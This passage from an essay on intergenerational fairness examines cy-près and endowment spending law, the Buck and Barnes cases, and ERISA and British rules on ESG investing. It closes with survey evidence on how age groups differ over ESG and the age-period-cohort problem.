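When a charity's purpose no longer works, a court can redirect the money under a doctrine called cy-près, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". Traditionally, the court first asks whether the purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal, and if so, whether the donor had a broader charitable aim or cared only about that project. If the donor had a broader aim, the court chooses a new purpose close to the old one. Otherwise, the gift fails and the money may go back to the donor's heirs. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), a Massachusetts court redirected a bequest for promoting the end of slavery to helping former slaves, because the United States had abolished slavery since the donor's death. Many states now also allow a change when the original purpose has become wasteful, and presume that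 the donor had a broader aim.

A related power, called deviation, lets a court change the way trustees pursue a purpose without changing the purpose itself.

The Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act (UPMIFA), a 2006 model law that every state except Pennsylvania has adopted, applies these ideas to the endowments of universities and other charities. Under its predecessor, a charity could not spend from an endowment that had fallen below the dollar value of the original gifts. UPMIFA instead requires the charity to spend prudently, considering the fund's purpose and intended duration, inflation, expected returns and the charity's other resources. States can add a presumption that spending more than 7% in a year is imprudent.

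UPMIFA also makes old conditions easier to change. A living donor can agree to release a condition. Otherwise the charity usually has to go to court. But if a fund is worth less than $25,000 and is over twenty years old, the charity can change an outdated condition itself after notifying the state's attorney general.

### The Buck Trust and the Barnes Foundation

When Beryl Buck, a widow in Marin County, California, died in 1975, she left most of her estate in trust to help the needy in Marin and to support other charitable, religious or educational work there. The San Francisco Foundation was to distribute the income. The trust's main asset was oil company shares worth around $10 million. In 1979 Shell bought the company, and by 1984 the trust had more than $300 million to spend in one of the richest counties in America.

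The foundation asked a court to let it spend part of the income in four neighbouring counties, where far more people were poor. It argued that Buck could not have foreseen such a large sum and would have wanted to share it more widely. Marin County and California's attorney general opposed the request. During a long trial in 1986 the foundation gave up and agreed to resign. Judge Homer Thompson refused to change the terms. He held that spending the money in Marin was not impracticable, even if it might do less good there than elsewhere. A new foundation took over, and some of the income went to projects based in Marin that could benefit people anywhere, such as an institute for research on ageing.

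Mill's rule, which puts usefulness first, would have supported the San Francisco Foundation. But Buck's instructions were clear, and she knew that Marin was well off. If a court could move money whenever it would do more good elsewhere, almost no gift to a prosperous place would be safe. The foundation's best argument was that she may have chosen Marin because she thought she was leaving about as much as it could use, which is a question of fact rather than of her values.

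The Barnes Foundation's problem was too little money. Albert Barnes, who made a fortune from an antiseptic, collected paintings by Renoir, Cézanne, Matisse and others. In 1922 he set up a foundation to teach people about art at Merion, just outside Philadelphia. Its deed said that after his death the pictures must stay exactly where they were, and that the foundation must never lend or sell them. Before he died in 1951, he also arranged for Lincoln University, a historically Black institution, to nominate most of the trustees.

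By 2002 the foundation was running out of money. Three large charities offered to help it raise $150 million if it moved the collection to central Philadelphia and enlarged its board, which would reduce Lincoln's share of the seats. Lincoln objected at first but later withdrew its opposition. The attorney general supported the move. That left a few students to argue against it, and Judge Stanley Ott let them take part only as friends of the court. They wanted the foundation to sell land and works that were not on display. Ott concluded that this would not raise enough, and approved the move in December 2004. He reasoned that the building in Merion was a means to the foundation's purpose, which was art education. The collection reopened in Philadelphia in 2012, in rooms that reproduce Barnes's arrangement of the pictures.

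Barnes stated his terms at least as clearly as Buck stated hers, but courts allowed his to be changed but not hers. In practice, American courts ask whether a charity can carry on under its founder's terms, and much less often whether it could do more good without them. A founder who leaves plenty of money can therefore bind later generations more tightly than one who leaves too little. A board that wants to change its founder's terms also has less reason to keep the charity's finances healthy.

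### Guardians of the future

Many donors say only that their money should last for ever, so trustees must decide how much each generation can spend. The economist James Tobin gave the best-known account of this task in 1974. In a passage that Hansmann quotes, Tobin called university trustees "guardians of the future against the claims of the present". They assume that the university is immortal and care as much about later students as about today's. They should therefore spend only as much as lets the endowment support the same activities indefinitely, without counting on future gifts. Hansmann points out that Tobin was describing how trustees think and did not clearly endorse their view.

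The resulting rule is to spend the real return, which is the return after inflation. The table shows what happens to a $100 million endowment that earns a steady 5% after inflation if the university spends a fixed share of it each year. All amounts are in today's money.

| Share spent each year | First payment | Value after 50 years | Next payment | Total paid over the 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
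| 4% | $4.0 million | $164 million | $6.6 million | $258 million |
| 5% | $5.0 million | $100 million | $5.0 million | $250 million |
| 7% | $7.0 million | $36 million | $2.5 million | $223 million |

A university could spend 7% a year, stay within UPMIFA's optional limit and still lose nearly two-thirds of the fund's value in fifty years. Under the 4% rule, a university's annual payments take more than twenty years to overtake those of a university that spends 5%.

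Real returns vary from year to year, so universities smooth their spending. In the 1980s Yale estimated its long-run real return at 4.5%. Each year it spent 70% of the previous year's amount, plus 30% of 4.5% of the endowment's current value. If an endowment that had been paying out $45 million fell from $1 billion to $800 million, this formula would reduce the next payment to $42.3 million, whereas spending 4.5% of the new value would reduce it to $36 million.

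In practice Yale saved far more than Tobin's account requires. Hansmann found that Yale's withdrawals from its endowment, minus the new gifts it added, were below 4.5% of the fund in all but one of 66 years. After inflation, the endowment was twelve times as large in 1985 as in 1920. Dead donors were not responsible for all of this saving, because in the mid-1980s trustees could have spent the 34% of the average university's endowment that had no donor restrictions.

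### What if later generations are richer?

Hansmann's main objection to saving is that it takes money from poorer generations to give to richer ones. Today's students are better off than their predecessors, and he expects later students to be richer still. If average income grows by 2% a year, it will be about 2.7 times as high in fifty years. Fairness between generations would then favour spending more now, or even borrowing and letting later students repay the debt through higher fees.

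Hansmann considers a reply based on efficiency. University endowments had earned about 4% a year after inflation, while income per person had grown by only about 2%. At those rates, after fifty years a dollar saved becomes $7.11 and people are about 2.7 times as rich. If the benefit of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, saving the dollar does about 2.6 times as much good as spending it now. If the benefit instead falls with the square of income, saving does slightly less good than spending. The result therefore depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as people get richer, which is also central to choosing a discount rate.

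Hansmann says that even if the efficiency argument works, it is separate from fairness, and trustees would have to decide whether the gain justified the unfairness. He also thinks a university should count the gifts it can reasonably expect, since these give it less reason to save, and should allow for the risk that demand for its teaching will fall or that new technology will offer a better way to teach. A constant yearly payment is the best policy only under very special assumptions.

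Defenders of endowments can reply that growth is not certain, and that a research fund serves more people than a university's own students. *Why do universities have endowments?* (2011), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, imagines a university telling its graduates that it will use their gifts to climb the rankings for twenty years and then fade into obscurity, a plan few would find inspiring. If donors give more because their gifts will last, today's students may also gain from the saving. A large endowment also makes the university's promises to staff more believable.

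According to HistPhil (2025), a blog on the history of philanthropy, Hansmann doubted most of the usual justifications for endowments and was most persuaded by the one about perpetuating certain values and status. On that explanation, an endowment is partly a way for one generation to pass its values on to the next.

### Does a past preference still count?

Lechterman argues that the dead have no natural rights, whether rights belong to those who can make choices or to those who have interests, because the dead cannot choose and nothing can now go well or badly for them. He defends bequests because they benefit living and future people. In 1984 the philosopher George Pitcher argued instead that a broken bequest harms the person who made it, as they were while alive. If Buck's trustees had spent her money on yachts, she would have been making a plan that was going to fail when she wrote her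 will, although nobody could have known it then.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps explain why some wishes might outlast the person who has them. Parfit imagines spending fifty years working and paying to save Venice. He wants Venice saved even if he later stops caring about it, so the desire does not depend on his continuing to have it. A desire for lunch is different, because it gives no reason to eat after the hunger has gone. Donors' wishes are mostly like the desire to save Venice.

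But Parfit also considers someone who longed to be a poet when he was young and no longer does. This desire was not conditional on his continuing to have it either, yet few people would say that he now has a reason to write poems. If he wanted to be a poet because he thought poetry the best way to spend a life, and he has since rejected that judgement, he has good reason to ignore the old desire. The case is awkward for anyone who thinks we should weigh future desires as heavily as present ones because timing makes no difference, since past desires should then count as well.

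A donor who changes her mind therefore withdraws her support for the old instruction, and UPMIFA reflects this by letting a living donor release a condition. A donor who dies has not withdrawn her support, but her death fixes whatever she happened to want last. Mill complained that the law took a man's intentions on a single day and made them a rule for centuries, without knowing whether he would have kept to them the next morning. Likewise, members who were later persuaded against a pension fund's old vote have withdrawn their support for it, while members who died have not, though their successors never agreed to it.

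Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), argues that people should give some weight to the values of their past selves when they benefit from sacrifices those selves made. His argument resembles Madison's reply to Jefferson, and it suggests that a founder's claim may weaken with time. A university that has used a gift to teach Latin for 150 years has already done much to meet its obligation to the donor, so it owes that donor less than it would owe someone who gave the money last year.

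A founder's factual mistakes are easier to deal with than a founder's values. Someone who endowed a leper hospital wanted to help the sick and expected leprosy to continue. Using the money for other patients respects the wish and drops only the mistaken prediction. That approach fails when later generations reject the wish itself, as with scholarships that donors reserved for white students. American courts have removed such conditions from some old trusts, often saying that the donor cared more about education than about race. Some donors probably did not, and in those cases the court overrode the donor's values by applying a moral standard that would apply equally to a living donor.

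## May trustees follow members' values as well as their financial interests?

A trust's founder can bar investment in tobacco or oil in its deed. Most pension trusts have no such instruction. They exist to pay pensions, but many of their members have moral views about how the money is invested. Whether trustees may act on those views is one of several questions in the debate over ESG investing, and courts and regulators on both sides of the Atlantic have struggled to keep those questions separate.

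### Three reasons to sell the same shares

Suppose three pension funds sell their shares in an oil company. The first fund's trustees expect demand for oil to fall and the share price to fall with it. The second fund's trustees have no opinion about the price, but they know that most members think it wrong to profit from oil. The third fund's trustees never discussed oil. The firm that manages their money sold the shares because its executives wanted to look like leaders on climate change.

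All three sales might count as ESG investing, but people object to different things about them. Every trustee has to try to answer the factual question of whether oil shares will lose value. Whether trustees may accept a lower return because members dislike oil is a question about whose preferences should govern the money. Almost everyone agrees that managers shouldn't use clients' money for their own ends, but those who do are hard to catch because a manager with a cause will usually describe it as a way to make money.

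The factual dispute is harder to settle than either side tends to admit. As You Sow's *Proposed Labor Department ERISA Rule Puts Politics Ahead of Workers’ Retirement Security* (2026), a campaign group's statement, cites a University of Waterloo analysis of retirement plans at 12 technology companies, which found that portfolios without fossil fuels returned 8.9% more over ten years. Almazora's *DOL ESG rule proposal would bar tiebreakers for 401(k) fiduciaries* (2026) reports a Morgan Stanley finding that sustainable funds returned a median of 4.9% in the first half of 2026, against 4% for traditional funds. A new employee may be saving for forty years, and neither result is much of a guide to returns over that period. A decade of high oil prices could reverse the first, and six months is too short to show anything about a pension.

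### The American statute and its changing rules

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private-sector pension plans in the United States, including 401(k) plans, the defined-contribution plans that many employers offer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Labor's Proposed Regulation on Fiduciary Duties* (2026), the people who choose a 401(k) plan's investments are fiduciaries. They must act prudently, solely in the interest of participants and beneficiaries, and only to provide them with benefits and pay reasonable expenses.

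The statute does not say whether "benefits" means only money. The Supreme Court decided in 2014 that it does, as the Labor Department noted in its proposed rule *Financial Factors in Selecting Plan Investments* (2020). The case concerned a plan that held the employer's own shares, and the justices refused to count the supposed non-financial advantages of employee ownership as a benefit. After that ruling, an American fiduciary would find it very hard to justify a lower expected pension because members preferred it. The Department's rules have therefore mostly dealt with cases where following someone's values might cost members nothing.

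In its final rule of November 2020, the first Trump administration told fiduciaries to choose investments on "pecuniary" factors, meaning those they expect to have a material effect on risk or return. They could use other factors to break a tie, but only if they could not separate the investments on financial grounds and kept a written record of why. The Biden administration declined to enforce this rule and replaced it in November 2022. The new rule said that the economic effects of climate change could be relevant to risk and return. It also contained two provisions about values:

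- The tiebreaker test let a fiduciary who judged two investments equally good financially choose between them for a collateral benefit, such as lower pollution.
- The participant-preference provision let a fiduciary take workers' wishes into account when choosing which funds to offer, as long as each fund was a prudent investment.

Almazora recounts that 25 states sued over the 2022 rule in January 2023 and that Congress voted two months later to rescind it, by 50 to 46 in the Senate and 216 to 204 in the House. President Biden vetoed the measure. In July 2024 an appeals court ordered a new review of the states' case, because the Supreme Court had just told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. Martin, Amert and colleagues (2026) report in *Spence v. American Airlines* that the second Trump administration told the appeals court in May 2025 that it would replace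 the rule.

The Department announced its replacement on 23 November 2026. The proposal would remove the tiebreaker test and the participant-preference provision, along with every mention of ESG. It would add a statement that fiduciaries must act only to provide retirement income and financial benefits, and would apply the same standard to voting shares and to talks with companies. An automated digest of the Federal Register notice, AiSeek's *Labor proposes revised ERISA loyalty rule for investment and shareholder decisions* (2026), gives 25 January 2027 as the deadline for comments. According to the digest, the Department thinks that the two provisions conflict with the best reading of the statute, and that fiduciaries could use them to disguise their own preferences.

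The Department concedes that the proposal is not a categorical ban on considering ESG factors, according to As You Sow, which opposes the proposal. Weinberg (2026), in *News & Commentary*, therefore overstates it by calling it a prohibition. A fiduciary who expects floods to damage a property company could still avoid its shares. But a Department official told reporters that fiduciaries would "very rarely" find an ESG fund appropriate, and a cautious employer will probably avoid such funds.

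The best argument for removing the tiebreaker is that funds rarely tie, and a fiduciary can easily claim that they do. A fiduciary who likes a coal-free fund can stop comparing it with another as soon as the two look similar. The removal seems odd at first because if the two funds really have the same expected return, risk and fees, members lose nothing when the fiduciary picks the one that avoids coal.

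Little money is at stake for now. Almazora reports that about 5% of 401(k) plans offered an ESG fund in 2025, and that these funds held less than 1% of plan assets on average. According to As You Sow, the Department expects its proposal to move more than $15 billion out of ESG-related investments, about half of what ERISA plans hold in them.

The Department of Labor said in 2020 that it had been dealing with such questions periodically for thirty years, and most changes in its answers have come after elections.

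| Year | President | The Department's position |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Clinton | Fiduciaries may choose an investment for its wider benefits if its risk and return match the alternatives |
| 2008 | Bush | They may do so only rarely, and must be able to prove the tie in writing |
| 2015 | Obama | The 1994 position returns, and ESG factors may also affect an investment's value |
| 2018 | Trump | Fiduciaries must not treat ESG factors too readily as financially relevant |
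| 2020 | Trump | Only pecuniary factors count, except in a documented tie |
| 2021–22 | Biden | The Department stops enforcing the 2020 rule, then allows easier tiebreaks and participants' preferences |
| 2026 | Trump | The Department proposes to remove both of these provisions |

Over the life of a 30-year investment bought in 1996, the official position tightened in 2008, loosened in 2015, tightened in 2018 and loosened again from 2021. A fifth change of direction is now proposed, though Congress has not altered the basic statutory duty in that time. Fiduciaries have to keep reviewing what they hold, so an investment bought partly for its wider benefits under one president might need a new justification under the next. If they cannot find one, they can sell listed shares, but a stake in a toll road may take years to sell. The safest course for them is to avoid any long investment that somebody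 might later call political, including some with good financial prospects.

Department officials say the 2026 proposal should end this cycle, but the next administration could reverse it, just as this one is reversing its predecessor's rule. A change in the statute would last longer. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would restrict ESG investing by ERISA plans. A Supreme Court ruling on what loyalty requires would also be harder to undo, particularly now that judges no longer defer to the Department.

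### Spence v. American Airlines

According to Martin and colleagues, only one court has ruled in substance on how ERISA's duties apply to ESG investing. That case concerned a manager's conduct more than members' wishes. It began in 2023, when Bryan Spence, an American Airlines pilot, sued the airline and its benefits committee on behalf of participants in its 401(k) plans. Mikhaylina (2025), in *Spence v. American Airlines*, points out that the plan's line-up contained no ESG funds. Spence's complaint was about ordinary index funds, which hold the shares in a market index without picking between companies.

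The manager of an index fund still votes its shares at company meetings. BlackRock managed the airline's largest index funds, and Spence alleged that it used its votes and private talks with companies to pursue environmental and social policies. *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, quotes his complaint as saying that this "covertly" turned the core funds into ESG funds. He had dropped an earlier claim about particular funds. In May 2021, votes by BlackRock, State Street and Vanguard helped put three new directors on ExxonMobil's board.

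After a four-day trial without a jury in June 2024, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled on 10 January 2025 that the airline had breached its duty of loyalty but not its duty of prudence. Steptoe's *District Court Enjoins 401(k) Plan from Considering ESG* explains that prudence depends on how a fiduciary compares with others who do the same job, and that the airline's monitoring of its managers met or exceeded the industry's standard. O'Connor applied that standard even though he thought it was corrupt and accused powerful firms of rigging it.

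The duty of loyalty involves no such comparison, so the airline could not defend itself by showing that other employers behaved the same way. O'Connor found that the airline knew of BlackRock's ESG activity and did not question it. According to Fenwick's *Judge Finds American Airlines Breached Its Fiduciary Duty of Loyalty*, the committee never asked its adviser, Aon, to review BlackRock's votes and had not received the quarterly voting reports it should have had. O'Connor also found that the airline had let its own corporate interests influence the plan. BlackRock was a significant shareholder in the airline, which also had its own ESG goals.

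The finding about corporate interests rests on well-established law, because a trustee who does business with a firm may go easy on it. The finding about ESG is weaker because it assumes that BlackRock's votes served non-financial ends, which critics who spoke to ESG Dive disputed. One noted that in 2021 BlackRock had supported only some ESG proposals, apparently those it thought would add value. Victor Flatt, a law professor, objected that O'Connor had presented questions of law, such as what ESG means, as findings of fact, which appeal courts are much slower to overturn.

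O'Connor's remedy was also milder than his opinion. He had written that ESG investing is not in a retirement plan's best financial interests, and Bloomberg Law's *Airline ESG Ruling Imperils Work of BlackRock, 401(k) Managers* (2025) warned that nearly every plan in the country could face a similar lawsuit. But in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Final Judgment* (2025), dated 30 September, he awarded no damages, because Spence had not proved that the breach caused the plan an actual loss. He issued a permanent injunction instead. Under its terms, the airline must:

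- allow no voting or other shareholder activity for the plan that has non-financial aims and is not in members' best financial interest;
- appoint at least two committee members, for five years, who have no links to the plan's managers or advisers;
- certify to participants each year that managers pursue only objectives based on "provable financial performance" and vote only to maximise long-term returns;
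- report its financial relationships with the plan's managers, and publish their memberships of climate and ESG organisations;
- keep the people who handle its corporate relationship with BlackRock, or with any similar shareholder or lender, out of the running of the plan.

On 10 February 2026 O'Connor refused to reconsider but clarified the terms. The airline can rely on its managers' own yearly certificates if it logs them and an outside consultant reviews them. It had 150 days to comply. O'Connor also ordered the airline to pay $4,596,287.50 of the $7,907,760.60 that Spence's lawyers had asked for, and denied a $15,000 service award, according to Mealey's *Airline In ERISA Case Involving ESG Ordered To Pay Nearly $4.6M* (2026). The latest entry in Law360's list of its coverage, *Spence v. American Airlines, Inc., et al*, is about the fee award, and the list shows no appeal after the final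 judgment.

The injunction's terms "long-term" and "provable" can conflict, which matters to young workers. A risk that may cause losses in the 2050s can be important to long-term returns, but nobody can prove its effect on performance today. If managers read "provable" strictly, they will favour evidence from the past, and so give more weight to the years that concern older members. If they read "long-term" generously, they can go on voting much as before and change only the reasons they give. The four young Canadians suing CPP Investments say their fund has taken too little account of such distant risks, so a manager could face complaints from both sides over the same vote.

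### What British trustees may consider

English law leaves a little more room for members' values. After *Cowan v Scargill*, many trustees believed that they had to ignore everything except returns. The Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, reviewed the subject in 2014 and concluded that they were mistaken. It separated financial factors from non-financial ones according to the trustee's reason, so that leaving tobacco shares for fear of lawsuits is a financial decision, while leaving them because smoking kills people is not. Trustees should take account of any factor that is financially material, whatever its label. They may act on a non-financial factor if they pass two tests:

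- They have good reason to think that members would share the concern.
- The decision does not involve a risk of significant financial detriment to the fund.

The Commission said trustees could sometimes judge members' views without a survey. For example, they might reasonably assume that members object to weapons banned by international treaties. If most members opposed an investment and the rest did not mind, that could be enough agreement for trustees to act on. On a controversial question, with strong feelings on both sides, trustees should consider only financial factors.

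In the invented pension fund that polled its members about oil shares, 42% favoured selling in 2025, so its trustees would fail the first test. By 2045, 62% favoured selling, but the trustees might still fail if the other 38% felt strongly, so the test protects a minority in a way that a simple vote would not. In either year, the trustees could sell the shares for good financial reasons, whatever members thought.

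The second test affects age groups differently because small losses compound. Suppose £10,000 would grow by 5% a year after inflation, and following members' values reduces that return slightly.

| Reduction in yearly return | Loss for a member retiring in 5 years | Loss for a member retiring in 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | 0.5% | 3.7% |
| 0.5 percentage points | 2.4% | 17.4% |

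A member aged 60 would hardly notice losing half a percentage point of return a year, but a 25-year-old would end up with about £58,200 instead of £70,400. If younger members are also the keenest on selling, the people who most want the policy would lose the most money from it. That might make the policy fairer, but trustees cannot assume that a 25-year-old who ticks a box has worked out the cost.

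Since October 2019, regulations have required most British pension schemes to state how they take account of financially material considerations, including climate change, over an appropriate period. Schemes must also state how far they consider members' ethical views, and can lawfully answer "not at all". The two tests allow trustees to act on members' values, but members cannot easily compel them to do so.

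Ministers have tried to limit that permission. Their 2016 guidance allowed local authority pension funds to apply the two tests, but not to adopt investment policies that conflicted with British foreign or defence policy. In 2020 the Supreme Court held, by three to two, that ministers had no power to impose this limit. The money was held for members' pensions, and the state could not direct it as if it were public spending.

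Charities have more freedom than pension schemes because they have purposes other than paying people money. In *Butler-Sloss v Charity Commission* (2022), the trustees of two family charities with environmental aims wanted to avoid investments that did not fit the Paris Agreement on climate change. They asked the High Court whether they could adopt this policy, which could have excluded more than half of all listed companies. Mr Justice Michael Green said they could.

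He held that charity trustees must use their investment powers to further the charity's purposes, which normally means seeking the best return for an acceptable level of risk. When they reasonably think an investment may conflict with those purposes, they may exclude it after weighing how likely and how serious the conflict is against the likely financial cost. They can also consider the risk of losing donors or damaging the charity's reputation. But he warned them to be careful about making decisions on purely moral grounds, because supporters and beneficiaries may legitimately disagree.

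The values that counted in *Butler-Sloss* came from the charities' founding purposes, not from the views of the people they help. A pension trustee would have difficulty applying the same reasoning, because the purpose of a pension scheme is to pay pensions. But the method carries over. The judge asked the trustees to weigh a moral conflict against the financial cost of avoiding it, and did not require them to prove that the cost was zero.

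British politicians have since argued over whether trustees need more guidance. The House of Lords rejected a guidance power during the passage of the Pension Schemes Act 2026, and draft guidance went out for consultation on 5 November 2026. Guidance cannot overrule the courts, but it can reassure nervous trustees that they may do what the law already allows. It would help most where the two tests are vague, such as on how much evidence of members' views is enough and whether a loss that is trivial over five years becomes "significant" over forty.

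### Should money be the only standard?

Members of a large pension fund may agree about very little except that they will need an income when they stop working. Money is useful to nearly all of them. One retired teacher can give part of her pension to a church and another can give to a campaign against it, without either having to persuade the other. This argument for focusing on financial interests is stronger the longer a fund is expected to last, because nobody knows what workers in 2060 will think about nuclear power or animal farming, but they will almost certainly want their pensions paid.

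A single standard also makes it easier to hold trustees accountable. A board that pursues both returns and good causes can use either goal to excuse failing at the other. Members of a workplace plan usually cannot move their savings elsewhere while they keep the job, so they need this protection more than ordinary investors do. The Labor Department's worry about disguised preferences is reasonable, especially when a committee does not check how its manager votes, as happened at American Airlines.

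If financial interests are the only standard, opponents of ESG must follow it too. A 2021 Texas law forbids state bodies from investing in companies that boycott fossil fuels, regardless of expected returns. A federal appeals court has let Texas enforce the law while a challenge continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas Can Bar Agency Investment in Fossil Fuel Boycotting Firms* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Texas Fossil Fuels Ruling May Be a Step Back for ‘Anti-ESG’ Laws* reports that an Oklahoma court blocked a similar law for government retirement systems. It also reports that investors of various political views have complained that such laws keep them from using their best judgement about returns.

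The common-denominator argument assumes that members can use their pensions to buy whatever else they value, but some things cost much less to protect than to restore. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales made this point about company shareholders in 2017. If a factory earns an extra £100 by polluting a river that would cost £1,000 to clean, owners who care about the river are worse off with the £100. Similarly, a pensioner in 2065 cannot use a slightly larger pension to restore a coral reef. The argument is weaker when the fund cannot prevent the damage. Selling its shares may only change who owns them, so voting on how a company behaves is more likely to be worth some lost return.

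A ban on non-financial reasons may not stop trustees from pursuing their own causes. Forecasts about 2055 are hard to disprove, so a trustee with a cause can present it as a long-term financial risk, and an opponent can present it as a distraction from returns. The result of a properly run ballot of members is much harder to fake. The participant-preference provision let a fiduciary say openly that workers had asked for a fund. Without it, a fiduciary who wants to grant that request has more incentive to find a financial reason for it.

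One argument for counting members' values is that the money is theirs. Pension contributions are part of what people earn, and in a defined-contribution plan the members also bear the losses. An adult may put private savings into a fund that excludes weapons makers, even if its returns are mediocre, and it is not obvious why she should lose that choice when she saves through an employer. The US Department of Labor argued in 2022 that offering funds people want could persuade more of them to join and to save more, which would benefit them financially.

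The argument for following members' values is strong for optional funds, since anyone who does not want a weapons-free fund can ignore it. It is much weaker for default funds and defined-benefit schemes, where one portfolio serves everyone. Members who never choose a fund may not agree with the colleagues who answered a survey, and future members have had no chance to answer it. A majority that imposes its morals on a shared pool is using the minority's retirement savings as well as its own.

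Trustees should therefore give members' values more weight when a decision is easy to reverse. If a fund sells its oil shares in 2026 because members object to them, it can buy them back in 2036 if opinion has changed, and will have gained or lost the difference in returns over those ten years. If it buys a 30-year stake in a wind farm or a gas pipeline mainly because the members of 2026 approve of it, people who join in 2040 may have to live with the results until 2056. The two British tests apply in the same way to both decisions, although the members whose concern justified the 30-year investment may be a minority long before it ends.

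## How much do age groups disagree, and how fast do their values change?

Trustees who buy a 30-year asset because members approve of it are relying on that approval to last. Whether it lasts depends on how much young and old members disagree now and whether people keep their views as they age. Researchers know a fair amount about how savers answer surveys, but much less about what those savers will want decades later.

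### A binding vote at a Dutch pension fund

People often tell pollsters they would pay for a good cause and then don't. Bauer, Ruof and Smeets, in *Get Real! Individuals Prefer More Sustainable Investments*, avoided this problem by working with Pensioenfonds Detailhandel, a Dutch retail workers' fund that managed €20.8 billion in 2018. The board asked members whether the fund should put more pressure on companies that did badly on selected UN Sustainable Development Goals, and promised in advance to carry out the result. Of the 1,669 members who answered, 67.9% said yes, 10.8% said no and 21.2% had no opinion.

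Members had their own money at stake, because the fund can raise contributions or cut pensions if its investments do badly. It had not raised pensions for inflation in eight of the previous ten years. Even so, 58% of the members who expected the policy to reduce returns voted for it. The board acted a week after it saw the results, and the number of companies the fund was in talks with rose from 394 in 2018 to 568 in 2019.

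But the stakes were probably small, because the fund was already doing some sustainable investing and members voted only on whether to do more. Extra meetings with companies and votes at shareholder meetings are unlikely to cost any member much. A vote to give up 5% of every pension would have been a harder test.

The response rate was 6.7%, so about one in 22 of the members invited voted yes. Bauer and colleagues found that respondents' party preferences were close to the last national election result, which suggests that respondents were not politically unusual. Members who cared about the subject may still have been more likely to reply. But few members objected, and a British trustee with a similar result would have a good case that members shared the concern, which is the first of the Law Commission's two tests.

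In June 2020, during the pandemic, the researchers surveyed 3,186 members and told them what the fund had done. By then the fund had also shifted about €7.5 billion of shares towards companies that scored well on the goals. Of the members surveyed, 77.1% supported this shift and 56.5% supported the extra pressure on companies. Among the 246 people who answered both surveys, 98.8% of the earlier supporters were still in favour, and 76.9% of the earlier opponents now agreed with what the fund had done. The figure for opponents is probably based on fewer than thirty people, and people who answer two pension surveys are likely to be unusually interested.

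Smeets, Bauer and colleagues (2025) have since registered a Dutch experiment with higher stakes. Pension fund members take part in a binding vote that could multiply the fund's impact investments by five and might lower its returns. The registration lists no results.

### American investors from 2022 to 2025

Stanford's business school and the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at the university, have surveyed American investors every year since 2022 and compared their answers by age. The *2022 Survey of Investors, Retirement Savings, and ESG* asked whether an investment company should use its power to change companies' environmental practices even if this reduced the value of the respondent's own investment. Among people aged 41 or under, 85% said yes, compared with 35% of those aged 58 or over.

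A year later, support among young investors had fallen to 66%, according to the Hoover Institution's *2023 Survey of Investors, Retirement Savings, and ESG*. Amit Seru, one of the researchers, said they did not know whether the change was permanent. The decline continued in the 2024 and 2025 editions of the survey.

| Year | Respondents | Yes: Millennials and Gen Z | Yes: Gen X | Yes: Baby Boomers and older |
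|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,470 | 85% | 63% | 35% |
| 2023 | 993 | 66% | 45% | 33% |
| 2024 | 2,072 | 51% | 41% | 34% |
| 2025 | about 2,650 | 45% | 36% | 37% |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups fell from 50 percentage points to 8 in three years, almost entirely because young investors changed their answers. (The 2025 survey's summary gives 31% for the oldest group, but the detailed table gives 37%.) Answers on social issues such as workplace diversity followed the same pattern, and the share of young investors willing to accept a loss fell from 80% to 38%.

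The remaining gap looks larger in a question about amounts. The researchers asked people how much of a hypothetical $100,000 in retirement savings they would give up for the companies they own to reach net-zero emissions by 2050. In 2022, 37% of young investors would have given up more than $10,000, but by 2025 only 8% would. The share of young investors who would give up nothing rose from 9% to 34%, while among the oldest group it fell from 57% to 50%, leaving the two groups 16 points apart in 2025.

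The same people also answered the two questions differently. In 2025, 66% of young investors would pay something for net zero, but only 45% wanted fund managers to press for environmental change at the investors' expense. This may be because respondents were promised a result in the question about amounts, whereas pressure on a company might achieve nothing. A trustee could report a majority for or against by choosing which question to ask.

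Part of the fall since 2022 may come from changes in who answered. One company, Lucid Theorem, recruited the respondents in the first two years, and another, Prolific, in the next two. In 2022, 78% of young respondents claimed to know a lot about the stock market, and 78% said they owned a socially responsible fund. Two years later, the figures were 18% and 23%. Young Americans are unlikely to have sold so many funds and lost so much confidence in two years.

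The young respondents of 2022 were also richer: 28% held more than $250,000 in shares, compared with 9% in 2025. In 2022, the richest young investors would have given up about 14% of their savings for net zero, and the poorest about 6%. If each wealth group had kept its 2022 answers, the change in the mix of wealth groups would have lowered the young investors' average by about two percentage points. The actual fall was about five. But a change of recruiter cannot explain the drop in support from 85% to 66%, because Lucid Theorem supplied both samples. Between the two Prolific surveys, support fell by only six points.

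The researchers' explanation is economic. Seru calls ESG a "luxury good", which people give up when money is tight, and SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that inflation and higher interest rates had made young investors more pessimistic. The return they expected from shares over the next year fell from 15.9% in 2022 to 6.8% in 2025. If this is the whole explanation, their circumstances changed but their values did not, and support should recover when the economy does. But the share of young investors who were "very concerned" about environmental issues also fell, from 70% to 44%. Someone who can no longer afford to pay for a cause may still care about it, so the fall in concern suggests that either values or the sample changed too.

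### Age, period and cohort

When older members are less keen than younger ones on selling oil shares, three kinds of effect could explain the difference. An age effect comes from growing older, for example because people near retirement worry more about their income. A cohort effect comes from when people were born, for example because they grew up when oil meant prosperity. A period effect comes from events that affect everyone at the time, such as a jump in energy prices.

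Survey data alone cannot separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, because a person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year. If support for selling equals *a* × age + *p* × year + *c* × birth year, plus a constant, then adding any number *k* to both *a* and *c* and subtracting it from *p* changes the prediction by *k* × (age − year + birth year), which is always zero. Infinitely many combinations of the three effects therefore fit any set of answers equally well.

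In the invented example below, two surveys twenty years apart produce identical results.

| Age | 2025 survey | 2045 survey | 2065, if ageing is the cause | 2065, if birth cohort is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 70 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 50% |

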